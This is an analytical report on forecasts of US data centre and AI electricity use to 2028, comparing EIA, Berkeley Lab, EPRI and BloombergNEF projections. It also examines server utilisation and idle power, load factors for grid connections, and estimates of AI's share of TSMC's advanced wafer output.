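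On-site generation could account for some of the gap, because electricity that a data centre generates for itself does not count as a sale. The research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned data centres are "behind the meter", meaning that they have their own power supply (cited in Marshall, 2026, *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*). If on-site generation supplied a third of the 140 TWh, that would be 47 TWh, slightly more than the gap. However, many of the planned data centres will open after 2027. EIA's forecast also includes hardly any growth in on-site generation. Its total for all generators rises by 56 TWh in 2027, only about 3 TWh more than the rise for the power sector alone.

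EIA's forecast could also be too low. In an earlier edition, described in Energi Media's *U.S. Electricity Generation Set to Rise as Solar and Battery Capacity Expand*, EIA expected generation to grow by 1.1% in 2026. It now expects 2.7%, a difference of nearly 70 TWh. But most of this is growth that EIA had previously expected in 2027. The earlier edition forecast growth of 2.6% that year, to 4,423 TWh, only 20 TWh below the current forecast. The commercial forecast changed in the same way. Early in 2026, according to the American Public Power Association, EIA expected commercial sales to grow by 2.4% in 2026 and 4.3% in 2027, almost the same two-year increase as in its October forecast. EIA has therefore seen several months of data from a strong year and barely raised its forecast of 2027 demand.

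A shortage of power stations probably would not hold national demand down to EIA's baseline. In March 2026, EIA modelled a scenario with demand growth 50% faster than its baseline in the main data centre regions and one percentage point faster elsewhere, without adding any power stations. Existing gas and coal plants could generate about 125 TWh more in 2027 than in the baseline. Most regions could meet the extra demand, although wholesale prices in Texas were 79% higher. EIA builds its baseline partly from forecasts by the grid operators in Texas and the mid-Atlantic region. These operators rely on what utilities and developers tell them, so one might expect the baseline to be too high rather than too low.

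EIA's long-term model has data centre energy use growing much more slowly than Berkeley Lab does. EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) projects that servers will use 446 to 818 TWh in 2050. On Berkeley Lab's path, servers use about 425 TWh in 2030, close to the bottom of EIA's range for 2050. The monthly outlook uses different methods, so this difference does not explain the gap in 2027.

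The remaining explanation is that Berkeley Lab's path is somewhat early, because some servers will wait for a powered building after they ship. Marshall cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that about a third of the data centres scheduled to open in 2026 may be late or never open. EIA noted in September that grid operators in Texas have also paused new data centre connections. Smith and colleagues calculate that their path needs an average of 17.4 GW of new interconnection capacity a year from 2024 to 2030. The US grid has never connected more than 10 GW in a year, according to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), though BloombergNEF may define capacity differently.

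A delay would lower the 2028 share only modestly. If data centres ran half a year behind Berkeley Lab's path, they would use about 417 TWh in 2028, or 9.5% of US electricity. If the whole 42 TWh gap in the commercial figures were an overestimate, and growth continued at 24%, they would use about 412 TWh, or 9.4%. Most of the reduction would come from AI, since AI servers account for most of the growth. Subtracting 52 TWh from the AI-only estimate leaves about 220 to 280 TWh, or 5% to 6% of US electricity.

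So EIA's outlook is a reason to put data centres' share slightly below 10% and AI's closer to 6%. It is not strong enough evidence to reject Berkeley Lab's forecast, because some combination of on-site power, flat demand elsewhere and ordinary forecasting error could explain the difference between the two.

### Forecasts built from planned projects

Several forecasters start from lists of planned data centres and estimate how many will be built, and when. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research group for the electricity industry, published such a forecast in February 2026. Its lowest scenario assumes that most projects under construction are running by 2030, along with a quarter of those in advanced planning. Its highest includes all projects under construction or in advanced planning, plus 30% of those in early planning. According to Marshall, data centres would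 use 9% to 17% of US generation in 2030 under these scenarios. Smith and colleagues put EPRI's range at roughly 390 to 800 TWh.

EPRI's range is wide because nobody knows how many early-stage projects will be completed. Thomas Wilson, an EPRI executive, told Marshall that there was "a lot of uncertainty about how much of this actually gets completed". Berkeley Lab's 2028 forecast of 464 TWh is already above EPRI's lowest scenario for 2030, so reaching it would require developers to finish more than the projects that look most certain today. Data centres' share of electricity also varies widely by region. EPRI expects them to use 41% to 59% of Virginia's electricity by 2030, compared with about 25% now.

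BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, published two forecasts in July 2026. Its base case, built from announced projects, puts installed US data centre capacity at 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. The second forecast covers only AI servers. It starts from expected sales of AI chips, assumes that nothing else limits construction, and has the United States adding 207 GW between 2023 and 2033, out of 325 GW worldwide. BloombergNEF treats this as an upper bound and puts the gap between the two forecasts at 63 GW in 2033, which implies that the base case adds 144 GW over the same period. The true shortfall would be larger, because the second forecast excludes the capacity data centres need for other work.

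Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reports BloombergNEF's base case for data centres' share of US electricity: 5.9% now, about 12% in 2030 and 20% in 2035. The 2030 share is almost the same as Berkeley Lab's published figure, although BloombergNEF's 118 GW looks well below the 148 GW that Smith and colleagues calculate. Different definitions of capacity and assumed load factors could explain much of that gap. BloombergNEF's summary gives no figure for 2028, but growth at a constant annual rate from 5.9% in 2026 to 12% in 2030 would put the share at about 8.4% in 2028, or about 9% if the 5.9% describes 2025.

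BloombergNEF expects AI to account for more than half of data centre capacity, without giving a year. Half of data centres' 8.4% to 9% share of US electricity in 2028 would be about 4.2% to 4.5%, clearly below the 6% to 7% derived from Berkeley Lab. But the two estimates may not define AI use the same way. BloombergNEF's next-largest category is colocation, in which companies rent space in someone else's data centre, and some of those tenants probably run AI.

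### Other estimates

Few forecasters publish a share for 2028 itself. The consulting firm McKinsey did in August 2025, in a chart that the law firm White & Case (2025) reproduces. The chart shows data centres accounting for 5.2% of US power demand in 2025, 8% in 2027, 9.3% in 2028 and 11.7% in 2030.

Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) projects that data centres will use the equivalent of 10% of US generation in 2030, or 14% if demand grows 30% faster each year. The International Energy Agency's early-2025 projection of about 430 TWh in 2030 is at the low end of projections.

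S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* is at the high end, with 366 TWh in 2025 and 728 TWh in 2030. Its 2025 figure is more than 50% above Berkeley Lab's 234 TWh, but the two differ by only 12% in 2030. S&P Global may be counting different facilities or assuming a higher load factor when it converts capacity into energy. Its 2028 total is higher mostly because its 2025 figure is higher, and it projects slower growth than Berkeley Lab does.

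The table gives these forecasts as shares of US electricity in 2028. For those that give only a 2030 figure, the 2028 share assumes steady percentage growth from Berkeley Lab's 2024 estimate of 4.7%, or 192 TWh. S&P Global's share uses its own 2025 figure. Quantities in TWh are divided by EIA's extrapolated consumption of 4,430 TWh.

| Forecast | Starting point | Published figure | Share of US electricity in 2028 |
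|---|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency, 2025 | Equipment shipments | About 430 TWh in 2030 | 7.4% (derived) |
| Rhodium Group, April 2026 | Growth scenarios | 10% or 14% in 2030 | 7.8% or 9.7% (derived) |
| EPRI, February 2026 | Planned projects | 9–17% in 2030 | 7.2–11.1% (derived) |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | Planned projects | About 12% in 2030 | 8.8% (derived) |
| McKinsey, August 2025 | Not stated in the chart | 9.3% in 2028 | 9.3% |
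| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | Equipment shipments | 464 TWh in 2028 | 10.5% (derived) |
| S&P Global, 2026 | Market forecast | 728 TWh in 2030 | 12.5% (derived) |

The interpolated shares may be slightly low. Applying the same method to Berkeley Lab's published 11.8% for 2030 gives 8.7% for 2028, but the lab's actual 2028 forecast is 9.2% of the matching NERC total. Berkeley Lab expects faster growth before 2028 than afterwards, and other forecasters may too. Most of the central estimates are still between about 8% and 10.5%. They are not fully independent, because forecasters read one another's work and often use the same lists of projects.

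### Requests to utilities

The largest numbers come from requests for grid connections. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, has been asking large customers what connections they want. By 5 November 2026 it had replies covering about 177 GW, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026). That is more than Smith and colleagues expect data centres to need nationwide in 2030. At half load, 177 GW would use about 775 TWh a year, or 18% of current US consumption. The count is preliminary and does not show which projects will go ahead.

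Many of the projects in connection queues won't be built. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) quotes James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, as saying that the queues "were overstated across the country and especially in ERCOT" because of speculation by developers. Vistra sells electricity and benefits when investors expect demand to grow, so Burke has little reason to play the queues down. Patricia Taylor of the American Public Power Association told Utility Dive that developers commonly "shop around" a single project. Each utility they approach may include the project in its own forecast, so a national total of those forecasts can count it several times.

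Suppose a developer wants to build one 500 MW data centre and applies to three utilities, whose forecasts rise by a total of 1,500 MW. If the developer builds at one site and the data centre draws half its requested capacity on average, actual demand rises by 250 MW. A forecaster who added up the requests would overestimate the increase by a factor of six, even though the developer built what it had planned.

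In a July report for the Southern Environmental Law Center, the consultancy London Economics International tested such forecasts against chip production. It found that meeting projections for US data centres in 2030 would take 90% of the world's chip supply, which it called "unrealistic".

### Whether forecasters tend to overestimate

In *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (2026), Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, summarises a guide for regulators that he and four co-authors wrote with the energy organisation GridLab. They argue that forecasters are uncertain about both how much computing people will want and how efficiently data centres will deliver it. Duplicate or inflated connection requests may add to the error. They also describe a tendency, documented over decades, to overestimate how much electricity information technology uses,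 and they urge regulators to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth.

The history supports some of this, but anyone who assumed in 2020 that talk of rapid growth was exaggerated again would have been badly wrong. By Koomey's own figures, data centres' share of US electricity more than doubled in three years, from about 2% in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023. To reach 10% in 2028, the share would have to grow about 18% a year, compared with about 30% a year over those three years.

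Many forecasters have recently raised their estimates, which also seems to count against the sceptics. BloombergNEF's projection for 2035 rose from roughly 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW in December and 194 GW in July 2026. According to Marshall, EPRI's estimates are about 60% higher than those it published two years earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that S&P raised its projection by more than a third between October and April.

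These revisions are weaker evidence of rising demand than they look. BloombergNEF attributes its latest increase mainly to growth in the list of announced US projects, which expanded by 101 GW in about seven months. Rising demand would lengthen that list, but so would rising speculation. Of the 100 largest projects, 52, totalling 87 GW, belong to companies that have never built a data centre. BloombergNEF sees this as a risk to construction but does not predict that the companies will cancel.

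Berkeley Lab bases its figures on equipment shipments, so duplicate requests do not affect them directly, and the figures have not followed the same upward trend. This supports Koomey's warning about forecasts based on requests but does little to weaken the estimate of about 10%.

Construction times also limit what new announcements can add by 2028. BloombergNEF finds that the four largest cloud companies take an average of 5.3 years to plan and build a data centre, and other developers take 8.4. At those speeds, a project announced in 2026 will open in 2031 or later. Some developers are much faster, and BloombergNEF says timelines are shortening. Even so, most of the projects behind the recent upward revisions will probably start using electricity after 2028.

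## Utilisation and its effect on power estimates

Berkeley Lab's forecast depends on both the number of servers and how heavily they are used. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers doing inference (answering users' requests) will run at only 20% utilisation in 2030. Companies trying to rent accelerators in early 2026 found almost none available. Low utilisation and a shortage can both be true because people use "utilisation" for several different quantities.

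### Four kinds of utilisation

Suppose a company rents 1,000 AI servers, each with a rated power of 10 kW, to run a chatbot. On average, the servers work at full load for a fifth of the time and wait for requests the rest of the time. While they work, their chips do 30% of the arithmetic they are capable of. The site has a 10 MW grid connection.

| Measure | What it compares | Value in the example |
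|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic utilisation | Calculations done in a year with the most the chips could do | 6% |
| Server utilisation | Average load over a year with maximum load | 20% |
| Share rented | Servers that customers have reserved with all servers | 100% |
| Load factor | Average power drawn with the capacity of the grid connection | 34% |

The load factor uses Berkeley Lab's power assumptions, under which these servers draw an average of 3 MW, or 3.4 MW with cooling. The cluster has no servers available for another company, although it draws only a third of the power its connection allows.

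A chip can be busy while doing little arithmetic. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a set of power measurements from GPUs running language models, describes two stages of inference. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must reread the model's weights from memory for each one. Memory speed limits this longer stage, so the arithmetic units are less active and the chip draws less power.

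Researchers define server utilisation in different ways. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of servers running a job, whatever power they draw. Smith and colleagues define it as the average computational load, and the rest of this section uses their definition.

### The average power of a server

Smith and colleagues calculate an AI server's average power as:

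average power = operational power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

Operational power is the fraction of rated power a server draws while working, and idle power is the fraction it draws while switched on with nothing to do. The 2026 update gives the operational fraction only as a symbol, but it keeps any earlier method it doesn't discuss, which implies the 70% that Smith and her co-authors used in 2024. They had found that servers with eight H100s averaged 74% of rated power during training, and chose a slightly lower figure because some commercial work would not fully load the hardware. Idle power is 20% of rated power.

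The table applies the formula to one of these eight-GPU servers, rated at 10.2 kW. Its operational power is therefore 7.14 kW, and its idle power, at 20% of rated power, is 2.04 kW.

| Case | Utilisation | Idle power | Calculation (kW) | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 20% | 5.71 + 0.41 | 6.12 kW (60% of rated) |
| Inference, Reference Case | 20% | 20% | 1.43 + 1.63 | 3.06 kW (30%) |
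| Inference, 2024 assumption | 40% | 20% | 2.86 + 1.22 | 4.08 kW (40%) |
| Inference, both inputs at 30% | 30% | 30% | 2.14 + 2.14 | 4.28 kW (42%) |

In the Reference Case, an inference server uses more than half its electricity while idle, so doubling its utilisation from 20% to 40% raises its average power by only a third. The average is more sensitive to idle power, since raising idle power alone from 20% to 30% brings it to 3.88 kW, while raising utilisation alone from 20% to 30% brings it to 3.57 kW.

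### The High Inference Energy scenario

Smith and colleagues raise both inputs to 30% in their High Inference Energy scenario. The number of servers stays the same, but data centres use 782 TWh in 2030, 20.6% more than in the Reference Case. This is the largest effect of any single scenario in the study.

The formula reproduces this result fairly well. Smith and colleagues assume that training accounts for 20% of AI servers' power in 2030. Weighting training and inference accordingly gives an average utilisation of 32% and an average draw of 36% of rated power. In the High Inference Energy scenario these rise to 40% and 46%, so AI servers draw 28% more power, the same increase that Smith and colleagues report. This adds about 100 TWh to the servers' 357 TWh, and cooling and other overheads add another 33 TWh. The match doesn't confirm the 70% operational fraction, because 60% or 80% would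 give almost the same increase.

The same method gives a rough range for 2028. Training's share of AI server power falls from about 35% in 2024 to 20% in 2030, so interpolation gives 25% for 2028. The table scales the 225 TWh derived earlier for AI servers and adds 0.3 TWh of overheads for each extra TWh. The last column assumes all other US electricity use stays at 3,966 TWh.

| Inference utilisation | Idle power | AI servers' average power (% of rated) | All data centres, 2028 (TWh, derived) | Share of US electricity |
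|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 30% | 406 | 9.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 38% | 464 | 10.5% |
| 40% | 20% | 45% | 522 | 11.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 47% | 538 | 11.9% |
| 60% | 20% | 53% | 581 | 12.8% |
| 20% | 50% | 57% | 616 | 13.4% |

Even if every inference server sat idle all year, data centres would use only 58 TWh less than in the Reference Case. The error could be much larger in the other direction. With both inputs at 30%, the AI-only estimate for 2028 rises from 270–330 TWh to about 335–410 TWh, or 7–9% of US electricity.

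### Why the laboratory cut its utilisation figure

In 2024, Smith and her co-authors assumed 80% utilisation for training and 40% for inference. Both figures came from conversations with industry experts, with almost no measurements to check them against. For the 2026 update, the laboratory consulted experts again, individually and at an industry workshop in October 2025. Several said that 40% was much too high for inference.

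The experts argued that a company serving the public has to install enough servers for its busiest moments, so many of them are little used the rest of the time. They expected utilisation similar to that of ordinary business servers, so Smith and colleagues adopted their own existing estimates for those servers, which rise from about 10% in 2014 to 20% in 2030. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that there are still no verifiable data on inference utilisation. Both the old figure and the new one rest on expert opinion, although more than one expert supported the new one.

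Experts disagreed more about idle power. Some suggested it could reach 50% of rated power in commercial data centres, because operators change settings to keep servers ready to respond quickly. A hardware architect at a large chip maker supported the laboratory's figure of 20%, but could not say what customers do with the machines after installation. The High Inference Energy scenario uses 30%, a compromise that matches the laboratory's assumption for conventional servers.

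### Measurements of AI servers

The 20% figure for idle power comes from one eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, found that it drew 1.86 kW when idle, or 18% of its rated power. Idle power also depends on whether a program is loaded. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, monitored 14 H100s in commercial use for 18 days. GPUs with nothing loaded drew about 75 watts each, while those with a program loaded averaged 146 watts even when doing no work.

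This happens because the chip's clock jumps to full speed when a program opens a connection to the GPU, and stays there. The size of the model has no measurable effect. In controlled tests, Vadari found that loading a program added 50 watts to an H100's power draw. If the Brookhaven server had nothing loaded when Latif and colleagues measured it, a similar server ready for inference would draw an extra 0.4 to 0.6 kW, bringing idle power to 22–24% of its rating. Nvidia's newer B200 draws 23% of its rated power with a program loaded. A driver setting removes nearly all the extra power, so idle power could fall if operators adopt it.

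The L40S, a smaller Nvidia GPU, idles at a higher fraction of its rated power. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured one drawing about 110 watts with a program loaded but inactive, or 31% of its 350-watt rating. Based on these measurements, none of which is close to 50%, an idle power of 20% to 25% of the rating seems reasonable for large accelerators, and 30% is possible for a mixed fleet.

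The evidence on operational power is better, at least for training. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues found that even intensive training averaged no more than 76% of rated power. They combined the Brookhaven measurements with public benchmark results from larger clusters. Estimates that used rated power were wrong by 27% to 37%.

With the laboratory's fractions, the formula predicts 3.88 kW at 36% GPU utilisation, 5.97 kW at 77% and 6.78 kW at 93%. Latif and colleagues measured 4.68, 6.26 and 7.92 kW at Brookhaven, so the predictions are 5% to 17% too low. Part of the error may come from counting partial load twice. The 2024 report multiplied operational power by the share of time a server was working, so it made sense to lower operational power for work that didn't fully load the hardware. Smith and colleagues now define utilisation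 as average load, which already accounts for partial load. Raising the operational fraction to 78%, the 2024 report's estimate for fully loaded servers, would add about 22 TWh in 2028.

The relationship between power and utilisation is even less linear for inference. Wang and colleagues found that adding requests raises a GPU's power only until the GPU reaches its limit, after which users wait longer instead. Processing 256 requests at a time instead of one cut the energy per token by a factor of 17 to 72, so a lightly loaded GPU uses far more energy per answer. A steady stream of requests also keeps the GPU from returning to idle. A server that is lightly loaded all day can therefore use more electricity than one that runs at full load for a few hours and then idles, even though both have the same average utilisation.

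Lei and colleagues demonstrated this with eight GPUs and recorded requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud. They sent most of the work to a few GPUs and slowed the clocks of the others. Energy use fell to 56% of its previous level, while average utilisation barely changed. The slowest requests took at least 80% longer, so a company might reasonably prefer to spread the work out and pay for the extra electricity.

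Lei and colleagues also monitored 756 GPUs in a university cluster for 31 days and found that they used 41.6% of the energy they would have used at full rated power. This is close to the 38% derived above for the national fleet in 2028, but a university's mix of work differs from a company's, and the measurement excludes the rest of each server. GPUs assigned to inference were inactive for 61% of the time that they had a program loaded. When the team replayed request patterns from commercial services, the inactive share ranged from 14% to 76%. Utilisation would be lower than the share of time GPUs are active, because an active GPU often runs below full capacity.

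Researchers can now predict an inference server's power use quite accurately if they know its traffic. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes a method that estimates energy use to within 5% for most configurations tested. Researchers know less about how busy commercial servers are.

### Low utilisation during a shortage

The assumption of 20% utilisation is hard to reconcile with the 2026 market. When Chiam and colleagues tried to get a small cluster from every specialist AI cloud provider they knew, they found everything "firmly locked up". Rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and were almost two generations old.

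But this is evidence about the share of servers rented, not how heavily customers use them. Customers who fear they won't be able to rent more servers later have a reason to keep ones they barely use, so a shortage could even lower server utilisation. The 14 H100s that Vadari monitored had an average utilisation of 0.11%. The sample is far too small to show what is typical, but it shows that a company can leave scarce accelerators almost unused.

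The largest AI companies probably use their servers much more heavily. Chiam and colleagues report that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $6 billion in February 2026 and would have grown more with more compute. Such a company presumably fills its servers at peak times, and the daily cycle of demand alone would not reduce its average utilisation to 20%. For example, if its servers run at 80% load at the peak and average demand is 60% of peak demand, their average utilisation is 48%. The company can also fill quiet hours with training or with jobs that don't need an immediate answer. In Lei and colleagues' cluster, GPUs doing such work were inactive for only 12% to 13% of the time that they had a program loaded.

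Average utilisation of 20% therefore looks too low while compute is scarce, and 30% to 50% seems more likely. This estimate rests mostly on incentives, and it may not hold in 2028 if supply catches up. At 40%, data centres would use about 522 TWh in 2028 instead of 464 TWh, which would roughly offset the 40 to 50 TWh that construction delays might remove.

### Converting electricity use into grid connections

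Utilities need to know how much capacity to provide, which depends on the load factor:

interconnection capacity (GW) = annual electricity (TWh) ÷ 8.76 ÷ load factor

The Reference Case's 649 TWh in 2030 equals an average draw of 74 GW. At Smith and colleagues' load factor of 50%, data centres would need 148 GW of connections. The table repeats the calculation for 2028 and for higher load factors.

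| Year | Electricity (TWh) | Average draw (GW) | Connections at 50% (GW) | At 70% (GW) | At 85% (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 464 | 53 | 106 | 76 | 62 |
| 2030 | 649 | 74 | 148 | 106 | 87 |

Data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, which corresponds to about 44 GW of grid connections at a load factor of 50%. At that load factor, they would need 106 GW by 2028, which means adding more than 15 GW a year. The US grid has never exceeded 10 GW a year. At a load factor of 70%, data centres would need 76 GW by 2028, which means adding 8 GW a year, and 106 GW would be enough for 2030.

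Load factors are low even when servers are busy because the servers draw less power than their racks can supply. At Brookhaven, each rack has a 70 kW power supply for five servers with a combined rating of 51 kW. If all five trained language models at the measured 7.9 kW each, they would draw about 40 kW, or 57% of the supply. Maintenance, unfilled space and quiet periods would reduce the average further.

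Smith and colleagues note that the industry is trying to use more of its interconnection capacity, but a 70% load factor would be difficult to reach with servers as lightly loaded as theirs. AI servers that average 26 GW in 2028 at 38% of rated power have a combined rating of about 69 GW, or 78 GW with cooling. That is more than the 76 GW of interconnection capacity that all data centres would have at a 70% load factor. Operators would have to install more servers than their connections could run at full power and rely on the servers not peaking together. This is easier for inference than for training. Vercellino and colleagues cite a study of cloud data centres that found power use stayed about 21% below the limit for inference but only 3% below it for training.

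Busier servers would also raise the load factor. If connection capacity stayed the same, the 782 TWh used in the High Inference Energy scenario would raise the 2030 load factor from 50% to 60%.

Many utilities assume much higher load factors, partly because they often divide a site's average power by its actual peak instead of its connection capacity. Energy Central's *The Puzzle of Low Data Center Utilization Rates* gives the example of a site that has a 90% load factor by this measure but uses only about 72% of its capacity. The two figures are consistent if the site's peak is 80% of that capacity.

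Some assumed load factors are implausibly high, even when measured against peak demand. According to Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’*, utilities expect 90 GW of new data centre load by 2030, running at a load factor of 96%. John Wilson of Grid Strategies called this unrealistic, since even AI data centres need downtime for maintenance. At 96%, 90 GW would use 757 TWh a year, far more than the 457 TWh that Berkeley Lab expects data centres to add between 2024 and 2030. Independent analysts expect about 65 GW of new load, which at a load factor of 80% would use almost exactly as much as Berkeley Lab expects.

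## Measuring how much leading-edge wafer output AI takes

Berkeley Lab's electricity forecast starts from accelerator shipments, which can also be used to estimate AI's share of TSMC's wafers. Analysts have to infer that share because TSMC doesn't publish wafer counts by customer. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI accelerators (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of the world's N3 and N5 wafers in 2025. SemiAnalysis expects AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 wafers in 2026. Both estimates can be right because AI's orders are growing quickly and accelerators are moving from N5 to N3, the only node the SemiAnalysis figure covers.

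### Counting wafers from revenue

TSMC reports how much of its wafer revenue comes from each process family. Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer, then scales the result up to world production:

world wafers = TSMC's revenue from a node ÷ price per wafer ÷ TSMC's share of world capacity

Its central estimates are $20,000 for an N3 wafer, $17,500 for an N5 wafer and 90% for TSMC's share of capacity.

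For the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC (2026) reported total revenue of $33.73 billion and attributed 28% of its wafer revenue to N3. Epoch AI puts N3's part at $8.01 billion, so wafers must have brought in about $28.6 billion, or 85% of total revenue. Packaging, mask-making and other services account for the rest. Dividing $8.01 billion by $20,000 gives about 400,000 N3 wafers from TSMC, and dividing again by 0.9 gives 445,000 worldwide. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly figures gives these totals:

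| Wafers (thousands, summed from quarterly estimates) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, N3 | 712 | 1,278 |
| TSMC, N5 | 1,533 | 2,168 |
| TSMC, both | 2,245 | 3,446 |
| World, both | 2,495 | 3,829 |

The price per wafer is the most uncertain input. Customers negotiate different prices, and TSMC charges more for some versions of N3 than for others. Epoch AI uses a range of $17,000 to $22,000, which would put TSMC's N3 output in that quarter between 364,000 and 471,000 wafers. If the assumed price is too low, the wafer count is too high and AI's share looks too small.

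SemiAnalysis's counts suggest that this error is minor. It estimates that TSMC shipped 215,000, 285,000, 300,000 and 385,000 N3 wafers in the four quarters of 2025, or 1.185 million for the year. Epoch AI's N3 total is 8% higher, which Epoch AI suspects is because it assumes a fixed wafer price. Dividing TSMC's N3 revenue for the year by SemiAnalysis's count gives an average price of about $21,600 per wafer, which is within Epoch AI's range. Using the lower count would raise the four designers' share of N3 and N5 output by only about 0.3 percentage points. But N5 wafers make up 63% of the combined total, and Epoch AI has no similar check on them.

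### From accelerator sales to wafers

To count the wafers that AI used, Epoch AI starts with the number of accelerators each company sold. Few companies publish this, so it divides their revenue from AI chips by estimated prices. It then moves the sales back ten weeks, to when TSMC finished the wafers. A quarter has 13 weeks, so if a company sells 1.3 million accelerators between April and June, Epoch AI assigns the wafers for ten thirteenths of them, or one million, to January–March and the rest to April–June.

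Sales figures exclude chips that a company has made but not sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of this to data centre GPUs and divides that amount by what each chip costs to make to estimate the number of chips, because accountants value inventory at cost. It adds 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a GPU that Nvidia made for China and could not sell there after the US government restricted exports in April 2025.

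Google and Amazon need a different method because their manufacturing partners hold the unfinished chips. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each company would sell in early 2026, since TSMC would have made most of the wafers for those chips in late 2025. For Amazon, it extends the 2025 trend of about 17% sales growth per quarter. For Google, it uses a revenue forecast from Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce its chips.

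The last step converts the number of accelerators into a number of wafers. The table shows this calculation for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU with two large logic dies, using the parameters from Epoch AI's estimate of the chip's manufacturing cost.

| Step for the B200 | Value | Source or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die | About 800 mm² | Epoch AI |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 62 | Derived |
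| Accelerators' worth of dies per wafer | 31 | Two dies per accelerator |
| After faulty dies | 18.6 | Die yield of 60%, Epoch AI's most likely value |
| After failed packages | 14.9 | Packaging yield of 80%, the middle of Epoch AI's range |
| Wafers for a million B200s | About 67,000 | Derived |

To get 62 dies per wafer, Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, which leaves a disc 294 mm across with an area of about 67,900 mm². That is enough area for 85 dies of 800 mm², but rectangular dies can't fill the space along the round edge, so a standard approximation subtracts 23 dies.

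The number of wafers needed depends heavily on yield. Epoch AI allows for a die yield of 40% to 70% and a packaging yield of 65% to 95%. A million B200s would take 124,000 wafers if both yields are at their lowest (8 working B200s per wafer) and about 48,000 if both are at their highest (nearly 21 per wafer).

Epoch AI handles such ranges with Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the whole calculation 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. One run might use a die yield of 52% and a packaging yield of 88%, and the next might use 64% and 71%. The probability of each input falls in a straight line from its most likely value to zero at each end of the range. Epoch AI reports the median and the interval that contains the middle 90% of results.

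The simulation draws each input independently, so a high value for one often offsets a low value for another, but real errors may not cancel this way. If TSMC's yields on large dies were generally worse than analysts believe, every Nvidia chip would need more wafers than Epoch AI estimates, and the true uncertainty would be wider than Epoch AI's interval.

### What the four designers used in 2025

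Epoch AI first estimated that the four designers used about 12% of the world's 3.2 to 3.5 million N3 and N5 wafers, over 90% of CoWoS capacity and over 90% of HBM by value. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) then put the logic share at about 11%. A still later Epoch AI method lowers the shares to about 10% of logic wafers, 87% of CoWoS and 90% of HBM.

Most of the change from 12% to 10% comes from using a larger figure for total wafer output. The first estimate assumed a lag of 16 weeks between making the logic dies and shipping the accelerator, so it compared the accelerators of 2025 with wafers from about September 2024 to August 2025. The later estimate counts wafers that TSMC finished in calendar 2025, when output was higher. The two estimates of AI's wafer use are close, since 12% of 3.35 million is about 400,000 wafers and 10% of 3.83 million is about 380,000.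 World output of these wafers grew by 53% in 2025, so moving the window by a few months noticeably changes the share.

Both percentages are shares of world production. TSMC makes the logic dies for all of these accelerators, so the four designers' share of TSMC's N3 and N5 wafers is slightly higher, at about 11% by the later method. Nvidia accounts for nearly three quarters of that share. In 2024 the four designers used about 177,000 wafers, or 7.1% of world output, so their wafer use more than doubled in a year.

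AI's shares of CoWoS and HBM are much larger because hardly anything else uses them. Phones and laptops need advanced logic wafers but not CoWoS or HBM. This also made logic wafers easier for accelerator designers to get. When CoWoS ran short in early 2025, the four designers were already using 99% of it and had to wait for TSMC to install more, whereas a designer short of logic wafers could outbid a phone maker. Epoch AI estimates that the four spent $52.1 billion on components in 2025, including $7.0 billion on logic and $31.5 billion on HBM. Even if the price of logic wafers had doubled, their component costs would have risen by only about 13%.

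The 10% figure is too low for all AI chips because it leaves out smaller designers' chips, host CPUs and network chips. Epoch AI says it probably also undercounts Google's and Amazon's chips, because it can't see what their partners have in stock.

The yield estimate could be too high or too low. If the average die yield were 50% instead of 60%, the four designers would have needed a fifth more wafers, and their share would have been 12%. Epoch AI's comparisons with other analysts do little to check the yield estimate, because they cover packaging and memory. For example, Epoch AI estimates that AMD used 55,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while JP Morgan estimates 52,000. Their estimates for Google are 81,000 and 96,000, though JP Morgan's may include chips that Broadcom makes for other customers. Agreement on packaging suggests that Epoch AI's count of accelerators is roughly right, but it doesn't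 show that its estimate of logic wafers per accelerator is right.

Epoch AI calculates the remaining 90% by subtraction, so besides phones and laptops it includes untracked AI chips, any capacity that TSMC and its competitors left unused, and errors in the model. Phones are a large part of it, since Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than all four accelerator designers combined.

### SemiAnalysis's forecast for N3

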